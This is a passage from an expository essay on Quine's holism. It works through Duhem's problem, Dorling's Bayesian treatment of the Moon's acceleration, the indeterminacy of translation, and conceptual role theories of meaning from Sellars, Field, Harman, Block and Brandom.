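The two failures had the same logical form, as Verhaegh stresses, but astronomers resolved them in opposite ways. Minimum mutilation favoured positing a new planet both times. This was sensible for Mercury too, even though the planet doesn't exist, because nobody at the time had a better theory of gravity. But astronomers didn't follow Quine's procedure to the end. For more than half a century they went on using Newton's law, knowing that it gave the wrong answer for Mercury, without settling what was to blame.

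Einstein's revision was also less drastic than it sounds, because his theory gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's except at very high speeds or in strong gravity. Most of the old evidence for Newton's theory therefore also supports Einstein's. Quine and Ullian counted this as an example of conservatism even during a scientific revolution.

### Putting numbers on the blame

Bayesians think they can say more precisely which beliefs are at fault when a prediction fails. They treat a person's degrees of belief as probabilities. When a result comes in, the person multiplies the probability of each possibility by the probability the result would have if that possibility were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

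The best-known example comes from Jon Dorling, who applied this method in 1979 to a puzzle about the Moon. Astronomers had found that the Moon seems to be very slowly speeding up. Laplace derived the right amount from Newton's theory, and they hailed this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant that the same observations now conflicted with the theory, but they treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed an auxiliary assumption, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation are too small to matter. (If the Earth's rotation slows down, the days get longer and the Moon appears to go faster.)

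Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption a probability of 0.6, and regarded the two as independent. He then estimated how probable the observed result would be in each of four cases.

- If the theory and the assumption are both true, the result is impossible.
- If the assumption is false, some unknown influence is at work. Dorling put the chance that it would produce the observed figure, to the required accuracy, at 1/20, whether or not the theory is true.
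- If the theory is false and the assumption is true, a rival theory of gravity has to produce the result unaided. Dorling thought that only about 1/50 of the astronomer's belief in rivals would go to theories that predict an effect of the right kind and size. Multiplying this by 1/20 gives 1/1000.

| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Probability beforehand | Probability of the result | Product |
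|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. Newton's theory is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.018 ÷ 0.02006, or about 0.897. The assumption is true in the first and third rows, so its new probability is 0.00006 ÷ 0.02006, or about 0.003. The astronomer's confidence in the theory hardly changes, but the assumption, which had seemed more likely than not, now seems almost certainly false.

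Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, showed that the theory's higher starting probability explains little of this result. If one swaps the starting figures, so that the theory begins at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory drops only to 0.56 and the assumption still falls to 0.067. Newton's theory is protected because nearly all its rivals had just as much trouble with the Moon. Dorling concluded that when a group of hypotheses fails, the least probable one does not always lose the most probability.

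Changing the figure for the rivals can shift the blame from the auxiliary assumption to Newton's theory. Suppose we keep Dorling's other starting figures but assume that, if Newton's theory is false, the theory that replaces it predicts the observed figure exactly. The third product becomes 0.06, and the total becomes 0.08. The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.225, and that of the auxiliary assumption rises from 0.6 to 0.75. This is a rough model of how Einstein's theory changed the puzzle about Mercury. The observations of Mercury were much the same in 1915 as they had been for decades, but now a rival theory accounted for them.

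Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, denies that any of this solves Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she objects that Dorling started from a verdict scientists had already reached and found probabilities that reproduce it. Swapping the roles of the theory and the assumption throughout would produce the opposite verdict by the same mathematics, and the method gives no way to tell which verdict is right. She also objects that a probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of.

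Mayo's own approach is to judge hypotheses by whether they have passed severe tests. If nobody had severely tested the assumption about tidal friction, the Moon's motion did not discredit Newton's theory, because the assumption could still have been wrong. But the Moon's motion did not show that the assumption was wrong either. To show that, astronomers needed positive evidence that tidal friction was responsible, and giving the assumption a probability of 0.003 makes it look as if they already had that evidence.

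Dorling's robustness results partly answer Mayo's objection by showing that the verdict does not depend much on the starting probabilities, which are the figures that seem most like personal opinion. It does depend on the estimate of 1/50, which can't be read off the historical record. But people can argue about that figure by working out what the available rival theories imply about the Moon, and Dorling did some of this. The calculation is more useful for identifying what scientists should argue about than for proving that they blamed the right assumption.

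### Whether any hypothesis can be saved

In 1962 the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum challenged Quine's claim that people can hold any statement true "come what may". Suppose a hypothesis *H* and auxiliary assumptions *A* together imply *O*, and *O* turns out false. Grünbaum argued that saving *H* requires new auxiliary assumptions *A′* that, together with *H*, imply what actually happened, and nothing guarantees that any exist. People can always save *H* by changing what its words mean. For example, they can hold "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" true, even though people drink buttermilk safely, if they use "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. But if such changes are allowed, the claim that people can save any hypothesis is trivial.

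Quine wrote to Grünbaum that he found the argument persuasive, and that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". He did not mind if some of the rescues changed meanings, since he doubted there is a sharp line between changing a meaning and changing a belief about the facts.

Quine gave a different and better answer in *Pursuit of Truth*, where he said he had claimed only that scientists can stop a theory from implying the false prediction. Explaining what was actually observed is a further step, which they may or may not manage. When astronomers gave up the assumption that they knew every relevant body, for example, their theory stopped implying the wrong path for Uranus, but it no longer implied any particular path. Le Verrier's calculation supplied the right one, and Grünbaum was correct that nothing had guaranteed his success.

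Quine's weaker claim is enough to support Duhem's point that a failed prediction never forces anyone to give up one particular hypothesis. It also makes the idea of holding a statement true "come what may" much less striking. Although a person can always keep a favourite hypothesis, doing so may mean accepting a theory that predicts less.

### Why logic and mathematics sit at the centre

Statements near the edge of Quine's web are the ones people would revise first, such as the statement about brick houses on Elm Street. Seeing the houses there would be unlikely to lead someone to give up arithmetic.

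Statements don't get steadily harder to revise toward the center of the web. Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, notes that people are also reluctant to give up observation sentences, which lie at the very edge. Quine thought people protect these because they connect the whole system with experience, which is nearly the opposite of their reason for protecting central statements. *The Web of Belief* allows that people sometimes reject a report of a past observation when it conflicts with a long-established theory, but only in extreme cases. People mostly first give up beliefs a short way in from the edge, like the one about Elm Street.

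According to Quine, we avoid revising mathematics when a prediction fails because it "infiltrates all branches of our system of the world", so giving up part of it would cause damage everywhere. People say that mathematical laws are necessarily true, and Quine thought this necessity consists in an unspoken policy of protecting mathematics by giving up other beliefs.

Carlson argues that being useful everywhere can't fully explain logic's special status. Someone could give up the law of excluded middle and still accept "Tom is tall or Tom is not tall" because Tom is tall, just as people who learned about black swans could go on believing that the white ones were white. Carlson thinks logic is special because people *rely* on its laws. They accept many statements only because they inferred them from others, and without logical implication most of a theory would have no connection with observation.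 He therefore pictures the web as something like a wheel, with branching spokes growing from the centre to the rim.

It is hard to see how Quine's procedure could lead anyone to revise logic. Step 2 exempts sentences that the implication doesn't need, and a logical truth such as "It is raining or it is not raining" never adds anything to what other sentences imply. Striking it out would also be pointless, since it would still follow, even from no premises. Verhaegh's solution is that people revise logic by changing the rules that determine what follows from what. Quine did say that someone who denies "not both *p* and not *p*" has only changed the subject, but this gives logic no special immunity, because he said the same about the denial of any obvious truth. If a neighbour insists that there have never been any dogs, we will suspect that he uses the word "dog" in some odd way.

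### From the whole of science to clusters

The sets of sentences in Quine's procedure need only have critical semantic mass, so they can be much smaller than the whole of science, which was his unit in 1951. Verhaegh denies that Quine changed his mind and separates three claims that readers tend to treat as one: that all the sciences form a single system, that no statement is immune to revision, and, most ambitiously, that every prediction involves the whole of science. Quine kept the first two claims throughout his career, though he granted that in practice scientists can revise widely separate fields independently.

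Quine came to describe the third claim as true only in a "legalistic" way, and called it an "uninteresting legalism". Verhaegh explains that any derivation relies on a logic and a language, and a scientist is in principle free to revise either to save a theory. That argument seems to show less than Quine granted. It shows only that every failed prediction gives people the option of revising logic, which all the sciences share, not that the mineralogists' prediction had anything to do with the history of Carthage. A historian's beliefs about Hannibal played no part in deriving that prediction, and giving them up wouldn't fix it.

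Quine later held that predictions test clusters of beliefs rather than all our beliefs together, but this did little to weaken his case against Carnap. That case required only that we can always respond to a failed prediction by revising a belief other than the one being tested, and that no belief is permanently exempt from revision. Testing in clusters is enough for the first requirement, and the revisability of logic and mathematics meets the second.

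### Whether the centre brings back the analytic

Some philosophers think that Quine reintroduced the analytic/synthetic distinction when he gave the web a centre and an edge. Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language, argued in the 1970s that Quine's picture makes it easy to define both terms, which Quine had called unexplained. An analytic sentence would be one that no experience could lead us to give up, and a synthetic sentence would be one that certain experiences would force us to give up, however we revised the rest.

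Quine could accept these definitions and reply that no sentence fits the first, so the difference Carnap saw as one of kind is only one of degree. Gila Sher argues that Quine's model is still too rigid because it fixes the centre and the periphery, with logic, mathematics and philosophy permanently at the centre. She finds this hard to reconcile with his attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction. Toy (2023), in *Quine'ın Bütünselci Modeli Üzerine Bir İnceleme*, describes her remedy as a dynamical version of the model, in which the centre and the periphery can change.

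It seems Quine could have accepted Sher's amendment. He wrote in 1990 that "Obviousness resists change but does not preclude it", and nothing in his argument requires logic to keep its present place forever. Carlson answers the broader worry by separating two questions about a statement: how much of the theory depends on it, and what kind of evidence supports it. Logic differs from geography on the first question. Carnap needed them to differ in the kind of evidence that supports them, and Quine can consistently deny that they do.

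A harder problem for Quine is that his procedure for revising beliefs uses logic. It requires checking whether the remaining sentences still imply the false prediction, and the answer depends on which rules of inference one accepts. If those rules are also open to revision, it is unclear what settles whether a revision has worked. A physicist who wants to give up the law of excluded middle can work out the consequences with the logical rules she keeps. She could later reconsider some of those rules while relying on others, but she could not give up all of them at once and still find out what her theory predicts.

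## The step from shared evidence to shared meaning

When the heated litholite gives off no smell, the mineralogists can argue about which belief to blame without asking what their sentences mean. Quine thought the two questions were connected, and he argues for the connection in a few paragraphs of *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969).

Quine starts from Peirce's idea that a statement's meaning consists in the difference its truth would make to possible experience. If so, an empiricist should be able to describe that whole difference, at whatever length it takes, and so translate the statement into the language of observation. Carnap had hoped for such translations but had given up. Quine's explanation was that an ordinary statement, such as one about bricks, usually has no observable consequences "it can call its own", rather than too many to list, because only a sizeable body of theory has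 any.

His argument then runs as follows.

1. The meaning of a sentence is what would count as evidence for its truth (Peirce).
2. Theoretical sentences have evidence only in blocks, not one by one (Duhem).
3. So only blocks of theory have meanings, and a theoretical sentence has none of its own.
4. So any translation of a theory that preserves the evidence for the whole is as correct as any other, however it pairs off the individual sentences.

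Quine called this result the *indeterminacy of translation*. By "theoretical" he meant nearly every sentence except observation sentences, so the conclusion applies to most of what people say, not only to physics. But step 4 matters only if rival translations exist. Quine expected many, because a change in the translation of one sentence can make up for a change in the translation of another.

### Two translations of one theory

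Quine imagined a linguist translating Jungle, a language no outsider has ever learned. She can translate its observation sentences by noting when speakers assent to them. She has to guess at the rest, and she keeps any guess that leads to smooth conversation.

Suppose their physics includes two sentences, A and B, which they always accept. The table shows how two translation manuals might render them. It adapts a pair of theories that Quine took from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré.

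| Jungle sentence | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| A | Space is infinite. | Space is a ball of finite size. |
| B | Things keep their size wherever they go. | Things shrink as they move away from the centre of space. |

A traveller lays a measuring rod end over end in a straight line away from the centre. In the first manual's physics, she never runs out of room because space has no end. In the second's, the rod shrinks as she goes, so that each length covers, say, a thousandth of the remaining distance to the edge, and she never gets there. She can't notice the shrinking because her body and everything else she might compare with the rod shrink in proportion. With matching adjustments to the rest of the physics, the two manuals predict the same results for every other observation too.

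But the manuals conflict sentence by sentence, and the linguist can't switch freely between them. If she takes A from the second manual and B from the first, she gets a finite space in which rods keep their length, and the traveller should sooner or later hit the edge. Quine defined indeterminacy as the possibility that two manuals both fit everything the speakers do, yet give incoherent results when a translator alternates between them. The problem also arises within English, since someone who translated English into Jungle by the first manual and back by the second would turn "Space is infinite" into "Space is a ball of finite size".

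The example is simpler than a real case would be. The Jungle word that the first manual translates as "infinite" may also turn up in talk about numbers, and then the second manual has to adjust its translations there too. Quine conceded that nobody could produce a real example of indeterminacy for whole sentences, because it would involve too much of a language and linguists rarely manage such a translation even once. He relied instead on an artificial case by Edwin Levy, which also uses rival geometries. He thought less of a construction by G. J. Massey, in which the second manual swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some" throughout. It works only if the translator takes people to be denying whatever they say without being asked.

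Any sensible linguist would choose the first manual, because she assumes that other people think much as she does. Quine approved of this, but he thought that in making such choices a translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". He did not think that she might be getting a hidden fact wrong. In this respect he treated translation differently from physics. He was prepared to believe that reality goes beyond anything human beings could find out, so there may be a fact about whether space is infinite. But he thought a translation could be right or wrong only about people's dispositions to observable behaviour. Both manuals fit those, so on his view there is no fact about whether the Jungle speakers think space is infinite.

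### Whether meaning is evidence

That conclusion depends heavily on Peirce's premise, which most of Quine's critics reject. Quine defended the premise by describing how people learn language. A child learns her first sentences by hearing and using them in circumstances that affect both her and her teacher, and other people keep correcting her based on what they can observe. What happens in her mind between these public checks makes no difference to whether she has mastered the language. Quine concluded that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what people can gather from "overt behavior in observable circumstances". When critics said that the indeterminacy of translation was just a consequence of his behaviourism, he agreed, and replied that in linguistics one has no choice but to be a behaviourist.

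This defence moves from how people find out what sentences mean to what meaning is. Palaeontologists learn about dinosaurs from fossils, but that doesn't make dinosaurs fossils. Quine could answer that language, unlike a dinosaur, is a social practice, so a speaker who passes every possible public check can't be secretly failing at it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks meanings are private mental objects. But it shows only that public facts settle what sentences mean, and those facts include more than what would count as evidence for each sentence. They also include, for example, the fact that squirrels cause people to say "squirrel". Someone can therefore accept everything Quine said about learning and still deny that meaning consists in evidence.

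### Whether evidence comes only in blocks

Duhem's premise has better support, from both the toy theory of litholite and the history of astronomy. Ávila Cañamares (2002), in *La cruzada de Fodor y Lepore contra el holismo de Quine*, emphasises that Quine also argued for it from how people learn theoretical language. They move from observation sentences to talk of numbers and particles by small leaps of analogy, which nobody can retrace as a series of definitions.

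Cornwell (2002), in *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, argues that some beliefs have support of their own. A guest looks at a fruit bowl and comes to believe that there are two peaches in it. He doesn't seem to infer this from anything else. Yet if he knows that his host works for a company that makes wax fruit, he ought to hesitate, so his other beliefs also matter. Cornwell proposes that an adult starts from the belief that there *appear* to be two peaches, which the possibility of wax fruit doesn't undermine, and then checks his other beliefs before concluding that there are two peaches.

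Quine could accept most of this, because he made an exception for observation sentences. Each has its own range of stimulation, and he called them the place "where meaning is firmest". The two manuals for Jungle have to agree on how to translate "It's raining". So the argument in *Epistemology Naturalized* was never that *all* sentences lack meanings of their own. Much everyday talk is close to observation sentences, as Cornwell's peaches example illustrates.

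### Whether the premises are about the same sentences

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attack the argument. They accept Duhem's premise and reject Peirce's, but they also make the bolder claim that the two cannot both be true. According to Ávila Cañamares, their case depends on what a "statement" is.

If a statement is just a string of words with no fixed meaning, then it is trivial that people can keep it whatever they observe. They can let its words change meaning, as in Grünbaum's example of the toxic buttermilk.

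Suppose instead that a statement is a string of words together with what it says. Then, by Duhem's premise, what counts as evidence for it is contingent. The smell of rotten eggs supports the conjecture that litholite contains sulfur only because hydrogen sulfide happens to smell that way. If the gas were odourless, the evidence for the same conjecture would be different. But by Peirce's premise, what the conjecture says is the evidence for it, so different evidence would make it a different conjecture.

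Ávila Cañamares replies that this conflict arises only if each statement has its meaning by itself. Peirce's premise is about what meaning consists in and doesn't specify how large a unit must be to have one. Combined with Duhem's premise, it implies that both evidence and meaning belong to theories, and that a single sentence has them only as part of a theory. Anyone who insists that the sentence must have its meaning essentially, whatever theory it belongs to, is assuming that holism is false.

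This reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the claim that people can hold any statement true come what may look as trivial as Grünbaum said it was. If a sentence gets its meaning from its theory, a mineralogist who saves his conjecture by revising the chemical theory around it has kept the words but may have changed what they mean.

The argument about meaning doesn't need that claim, however. It needs only the logical point that theoretical sentences imply predictions together and not singly, and we can make that point without deciding what the theoretical words mean. Take the toy theory of litholite and replace its two unobservable features with made-up words. It now states that litholite is blick, that anything blick gronks when heated above 180°C, and that anything that gronks smells of rotten eggs. These three sentences still imply the same prediction as before, and no two of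 them imply any. The implication depends only on the logical words and the observational ones. So Duhem's premise can be about strings of words whose theoretical vocabulary is still uninterpreted, while Peirce's premise is about what could give those same strings a meaning. (Harrell (1996), in *Confirmation holism and semantic holism*, also offered a shorter version of Quine's argument to avoid the charge that "statement" changes its sense partway through.)

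### Accepting Duhem without Peirce

The premises are compatible, but a critic can accept one and reject the other. Fodor, an atomist, thought that "sulfur" gets its meaning from a causal connection with sulfur. In *Coping with informational atomism*, Jacob (2020) traces Fodor's hostility to meaning holism to two worries: that it would rule out scientific laws about what people think and do, and that it leads to relativism.

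On a view like Fodor's, each sentence of the toy theory makes a definite claim by itself. "Litholite contains loosely bound sulfur" is true if litholite contains loosely bound sulfur and false otherwise, even though nobody can test it without the other two sentences. Duhem's point still holds, because nobody can tell from a failed prediction which of the three is false.

Ávila Cañamares finds in Quine another route to meaning holism that does not depend on Peirce. Quine denied that there is a principled line between what belongs to the meaning of a word and what everybody happens to believe about the thing. Without such a line, it is hard to say that evidence is spread over a whole theory but meaning is not. Fodor and Lepore can answer that causal connections between words and things provide this line. Ávila Cañamares objects that they had promised to refute holism without relying on a rival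 theory of meaning. That is a fair complaint about their book, but it doesn't show that the rival theory is false.

*Confirmation and Meaning Holism Revisited* argues that more recent attempts to derive holism about meaning from holism about confirmation have another weakness. They draw conclusions about ordinary thought and language from claims about science, which may work differently. Quine saw science as continuous with common sense, but his best examples of shared evidence come from laboratories and observatories.

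Someone can accept that the whole pattern of evidence determines what words mean without accepting strong meaning holism, on which any change in one word's meaning changes the meanings of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that strong holism requires a further assumption, that every difference in what determines meaning makes a difference to meaning. Elections show why one might doubt this assumption. The votes together determine who wins, but changing one vote usually doesn't change the winner. Perhaps a small change in people's beliefs about koalas likewise leaves the meaning of "squirrel" unchanged.

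### Whether clusters are enough

Quine later held that clusters of sentences, rather than the whole of science, are tested against experience. This view still supports the conclusion that theoretical sentences have no separate meanings, because that conclusion requires only that each of them share its evidence with some others. Two translation manuals can translate A and B differently because the two sentences yield their predictions jointly, even though the history of Carthage has no part in those predictions.

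The later view gives much less support to the claim that all the words of a language depend on one another for their meanings. Verhaegh quotes Quine's 1975 remark that "modest chunks suffice, and so may be ascribed their independent empirical meaning". If a chunk of mineralogy has its own meaning, then changes in our beliefs about ancient history needn't affect that meaning. Many chunks overlap because they use the same mathematics, but this shows only that they have some sentences in common. The claim about the whole language needs a further argument that a change in one chunk alters the meaning of sentences that belong only to another.

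Theories that rely on laws with unstated exceptions, like the law about salt, also raise a problem. They have no empirical content by Quine's own definition, so by Peirce's premise they would have no meaning, even as whole clusters. Quine avoided this conclusion by using a looser standard, though he called it ill-defined. It treats two theories as equivalent if whatever would count for or against one counts equally for or against the other.

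### What Quine concluded about meanings

Quine thought the indeterminacy of translation shows that the notion of propositions, as meanings shared by sentences of different languages, is untenable. He recognised no entities without a standard for when two of them are the same, and the two manuals for Jungle show that no such standard exists for the meanings of sentences in different languages.

Quine did look for a more modest notion of sameness of meaning within one language. He considered treating two sentences as equivalent if substituting one for the other never changes the empirical content of any set of sentences. He thought this sounded right in principle but that people could seldom apply it. The test also runs into the trick that defeated Ayer. "Tom is a bachelor" and "If Tom is a bachelor, then the birds sing when the sun comes up" together imply a prediction about birds. If we replace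 only the first with "Tom is an unmarried man", the prediction no longer follows by logic alone. "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" therefore fail the test, though nearly everyone would call them synonymous.

His other proposal errs in the opposite direction. Under it, two terms are synonymous for a speaker who believes they are true of the same things. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are then synonymous for anyone who has learned that the same animals have both, although Quine had used this same pair against such a test in 1951. He offered the new notion as a limited substitute and didn't claim that it captured what philosophers had meant by "meaning".

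Quine did not think these conclusions threatened the study of language. He argued that dictionaries serve to teach people to use sentences, not to state meanings. A dictionary may give a phrase that can replace the word, facts about the thing, or a description of how people use the word, and lexicographers need no theory of synonymy to choose among these. He thought understanding a word was a matter of degree, shown by how smoothly a person handles the many sentences that contain it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he did not dismiss talk of meaning as nonsense, but he thought the notion had not earned a place in serious science.

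In *Holism*, Block (1998) calls Quine's confirmation holism the best-known motivation for holism about meaning. But Quine himself claimed only that most sentences have no separate meanings and that translators have some freedom in dealing with them. Philosophers who hold that a word does have a meaning, and that it is the word's place in the web, are proposing a positive theory that he never offered.

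## Theories that identify meaning with conceptual role

Quine thought that most sentences have no separate meanings. Other philosophers accepted much of his picture of connected beliefs but concluded that a word does have a meaning, which it gets from its connections with other words, with perception and with action. This view is called *conceptual role semantics*.

The view works best for logical words. We can't explain "and" by pointing to something in the world. But someone who infers "It's cold and it's wet" from "It's cold" and "It's wet", and infers each of those from the longer sentence, seems to know everything about what "and" means. The view also suits scientific words. The philosopher of mind Ned Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, points out that nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" for a beginner in words she already knows. She learns to use them together,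 by solving problems.

Conceptual roles also help explain how two names for the same thing can differ in meaning. A person may accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does, although the two are the same substance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* attributes this to the different inferences she makes with each name.

A thought's conceptual role covers only the causes and effects that matter to perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Words and thoughts have many other effects that are irrelevant to meaning. Happy thoughts might improve a person's health, for example. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) compares conceptual role with the culinary role of herring. Herring affect many things, including penguins, but their culinary role covers only the causes and effects that concern human dining. Conceptual roles belong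 primarily to sentences, and a word's role is what it contributes to the roles of sentences.

*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (Chalmers 2021) traces the view to Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). Carnap, whose theory of meaning Quine attacked, therefore also helped found the main successor to that theory.

### Sellars: moves into language, within it and out of it

Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), an American philosopher responding to Carnap, compared speaking a language to making moves in a game. Someone sees a ripe tomato and says "That's red", which is a *language-entry* move. From this she infers "That's coloured" and "That isn't green", which are moves within the language. Then she says "I'll pick it now" and picks it, which is a *language-departure* move. For Sellars, the meaning of "red" depends on all three kinds of move.

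Sellars treats observation as an entry move into language, but his account of it differs from Quine's. Quine held that a person can master an observation sentence as a whole, by associating it with a range of stimulation, before she knows any other sentence. Sellars thought this association isn't enough for having a concept. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature without understanding anything about heat, and a person who has the concept of red must also know that red things are coloured and aren't blue. So for Sellars even observation sentences, at the edge of the web, depend on other sentences for their meaning, which makes it harder to see how a child could learn them first.

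Some philosophers leave out the entry and departure moves. Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* describes a computer program, Cassie, whose beliefs form a network of labelled nodes. When told that something "is round", Cassie creates a node for roundness, and when told that round things have curved surfaces, it adds further links. The meaning of "round" for Cassie is the node's place in the whole network, so the meaning grows as Cassie learns. Rapaport thinks that Cassie needs only these internal links to understand the word, and that only an outside observer can say which things the word stands for.

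In support he cites a remark by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that if somebody replaced every label in a large enough network with a meaningless code, people could work out what each label had been. But they would use their knowledge of the world to do this, so the example doesn't show that the network contains that knowledge.

### Field: equal probabilities

Hartry Field gave the most precise definition of conceptual role in a 1977 paper, *Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role*. He used degrees of belief, as Dorling did in his calculation about the Moon. Two sentences *A* and *B* have the same conceptual role for a person if, for every sentence *C* in her language,

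P(*A* | *C*) = P(*B* | *C*).

P(*A* | *C*) is the probability she gives to *A* on the assumption that *C* is true.

Suppose a vet is about to listen through a stethoscope to an unfamiliar animal in a covered box. She spreads her belief over five possibilities.

| Organs | Audible heartbeat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| heart and kidney | yes | 0.80 |
| heart and kidney | no | 0.08 |
| heart only | yes | 0.02 |
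| kidney only | no | 0.02 |
| neither | no | 0.08 |

To get the probability of a sentence given an assumption, we keep only the rows where the assumption holds, then divide the total probability of those where the sentence is also true by the total for all the rows we kept. If she hears a heartbeat, two rows remain, with a total of 0.82. The animal has a kidney only in the first, which has probability 0.80, so the probability of a kidney is 0.80 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.98.

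| Assumption | "It has a heart" | "It doesn't lack a heart" | "It has a kidney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| heartbeat | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| no heartbeat | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

"It has a heart" and "It doesn't lack a heart" have the same probability in every row, and would on any further assumption, so they have the same role for her. "It has a heart" and "It has a kidney" start out equally probable, but their probabilities differ once she listens. Field's definition therefore gives different roles to the pair that caused trouble for Quine's late account of synonymy.

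Another attractive feature of the definition is that two sentences that share a role still share one after she learns some new fact *E* and updates her beliefs in the Bayesian way. Her new probability for *A* given *C* is her old probability for *A* given both *C* and *E*, so if *A* and *B* were equally probable on every assumption before, they still are.

Learning can, however, give two sentences the same role. Suppose the vet becomes completely certain that an animal has a heart if and only if it has a kidney. The probabilities in the two middle rows, "heart only" and "kidney only", drop to zero, and "It has a heart" now has the same probability as "It has a kidney" on every assumption she thinks possible. By Field's definition the two sentences now share a role, even though she has only learned some biology.

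One could respond by letting her consider assumptions she is certain are false, such as that the animal has a heart and no kidney. The two sentences then differ in conceptual role again. But "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" will also differ, unless she refuses even to suppose that Tom is a married bachelor. The difference between what she is certain is false and what she can't coherently suppose looks very much like the difference between synthetic and analytic falsehoods.

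Field's definition gives observation no special place. Observation reports are among the sentences that can serve as *C*, and experience matters because it changes the probabilities. Block thinks the definition leaves out an important part of reasoning, because a Bayesian can shift belief among hypotheses she already has but needs some other process to invent a new one. The definition also fits an ideal reasoner better than a real one. Gilbert Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion conditional probabilities, since thirty sentences can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations.

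### Harman and Block: where the role ends

Harman objected that Field's account of conceptual roles left out their connections to the world. He thought that a concept is the concept of red partly because red objects prompt people to use it, and the concept of danger partly because of how it makes people act. Philosophers call roles that include things outside the body, as Harman's do, "long-armed", and roles confined to the body "short-armed".

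The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth just like Earth, except that in place of water it has a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. A person on Earth and her exact double there have the same short-armed roles for the word "water", but her word refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ. Suppose an astronaut from Earth splashes down in a sea of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". Putnam judged the message false, and Harman agreed. Harman therefore said that the role of her word depends on what she normally uses it for, not on what she is perceiving at that moment. A person who can't tell elms from beeches raises a similar problem, which Harman solved by including in the role of "elm" what the word does in the minds of experts.

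Block objected that Harman was tacitly building a theory of reference into conceptual roles, one case at a time. His own *two-factor theory* instead divides an expression's meaning into an internal factor, its short-armed conceptual role, and an external factor, its relation to things in the world. Conceptual role accounts for what Block calls *narrow* content, the part of a thought's content fixed inside the thinker. Reference and truth conditions make up the thought's *wide* content, and a further theory, perhaps a causal one, is needed to explain them.

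Suppose a man on Earth and his double both notice that their trousers are on fire, and each thinks that luckily there is water in the swimming pool in front of him. The internal factor, which they share, explains why both jump in. The external factor explains why their thoughts concern different liquids. The external factor can also stay the same while the internal factor differs. If Block says "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", both sentences are true in the same circumstances. Only the first is sure to make him jump aside, because he might believe that he is Napoleon.

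Block's conceptual roles begin with stimulation of the senses, as Quine's account of observation does, while Harman's begin with the things people see. Quine and Davidson had disagreed in much the same way about where to locate evidence. Block suspected that his disagreement with Harman might be only verbal, since a long-armed role like Harman's can be divided at the skin into a short-armed role like Block's and something very like a theory of reference. That seems right as far as the facts about any one speaker go, but the theories differ on whether the internal part deserves separate treatment. Block thought it does because it explains what people do.

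Fodor also joked about someone claiming that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a book in the New York Public Library. The question would then be about a book instead of Napoleon. Block used the two-factor theory to reply that the external factor, not conceptual role, determines what a sentence is about. This reply does not explain what keeps the two factors suitably matched.

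### Brandom: commitments and entitlements

People make mistaken inferences. They take coyotes for dogs, and many gamblers think that a run of losses makes a win more likely. If a word's meaning is whatever someone is disposed to do with it, it is hard to see how she could ever use it wrongly. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this problem with arithmetic. When someone says that 57 + 65 = 5, her answer is the same whether she is adding badly or correctly applying some odd function of her own that agrees with addition everywhere else.

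Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), identified a sentence's role with the inferences that people *ought* to make or *may* make. A mineralogist who asserts "Litholite contains loosely bound sulfur" undertakes a *commitment* to what follows from it, such as that litholite contains sulfur, even if she doesn't notice that it follows. Her colleagues can ask whether she has any *entitlement* to the claim, and she may answer by inferring it from other claims to which she is entitled. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

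Brandom treats observation as a way to become entitled to a claim without inferring it from another. A chemist who smells rotten eggs and says "Hydrogen sulfide" is entitled to the claim because she is a reliable judge of such smells. Her report still gets its content from what follows from it and what it rules out, as Sellars had said. A colleague can challenge her entitlement, for example by pointing out that another gas smells the same.

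Brandom can explain mistakes easily, because a person can fail to make the inferences she ought to make. But he has to take some notion of correctness as basic, whereas Block, Field and Harman hoped to explain meaning in causal or psychological terms. Brandom thinks people create the norms themselves, by holding one another to what they say. Like the others, he still has to explain how many of a word's inferences belong to its meaning.

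### Defining several words at once

Conceptual roles that depend on each other can be specified together, using a technique that David Lewis developed around 1970 from an idea of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930). Without it, all these theories would seem circular, because the role of "force" involves "mass" and the role of "mass" involves "force", so neither role could be specified first. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 illustrate the principle. Neither equation alone determines *x* or *y*, but together they determine that *x* is 7 and *y* is 3.

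For a theory, the technique goes like this.

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence.
2. Replace each word that needs a definition with a variable.
3. State that exactly one set of things fits the resulting description.
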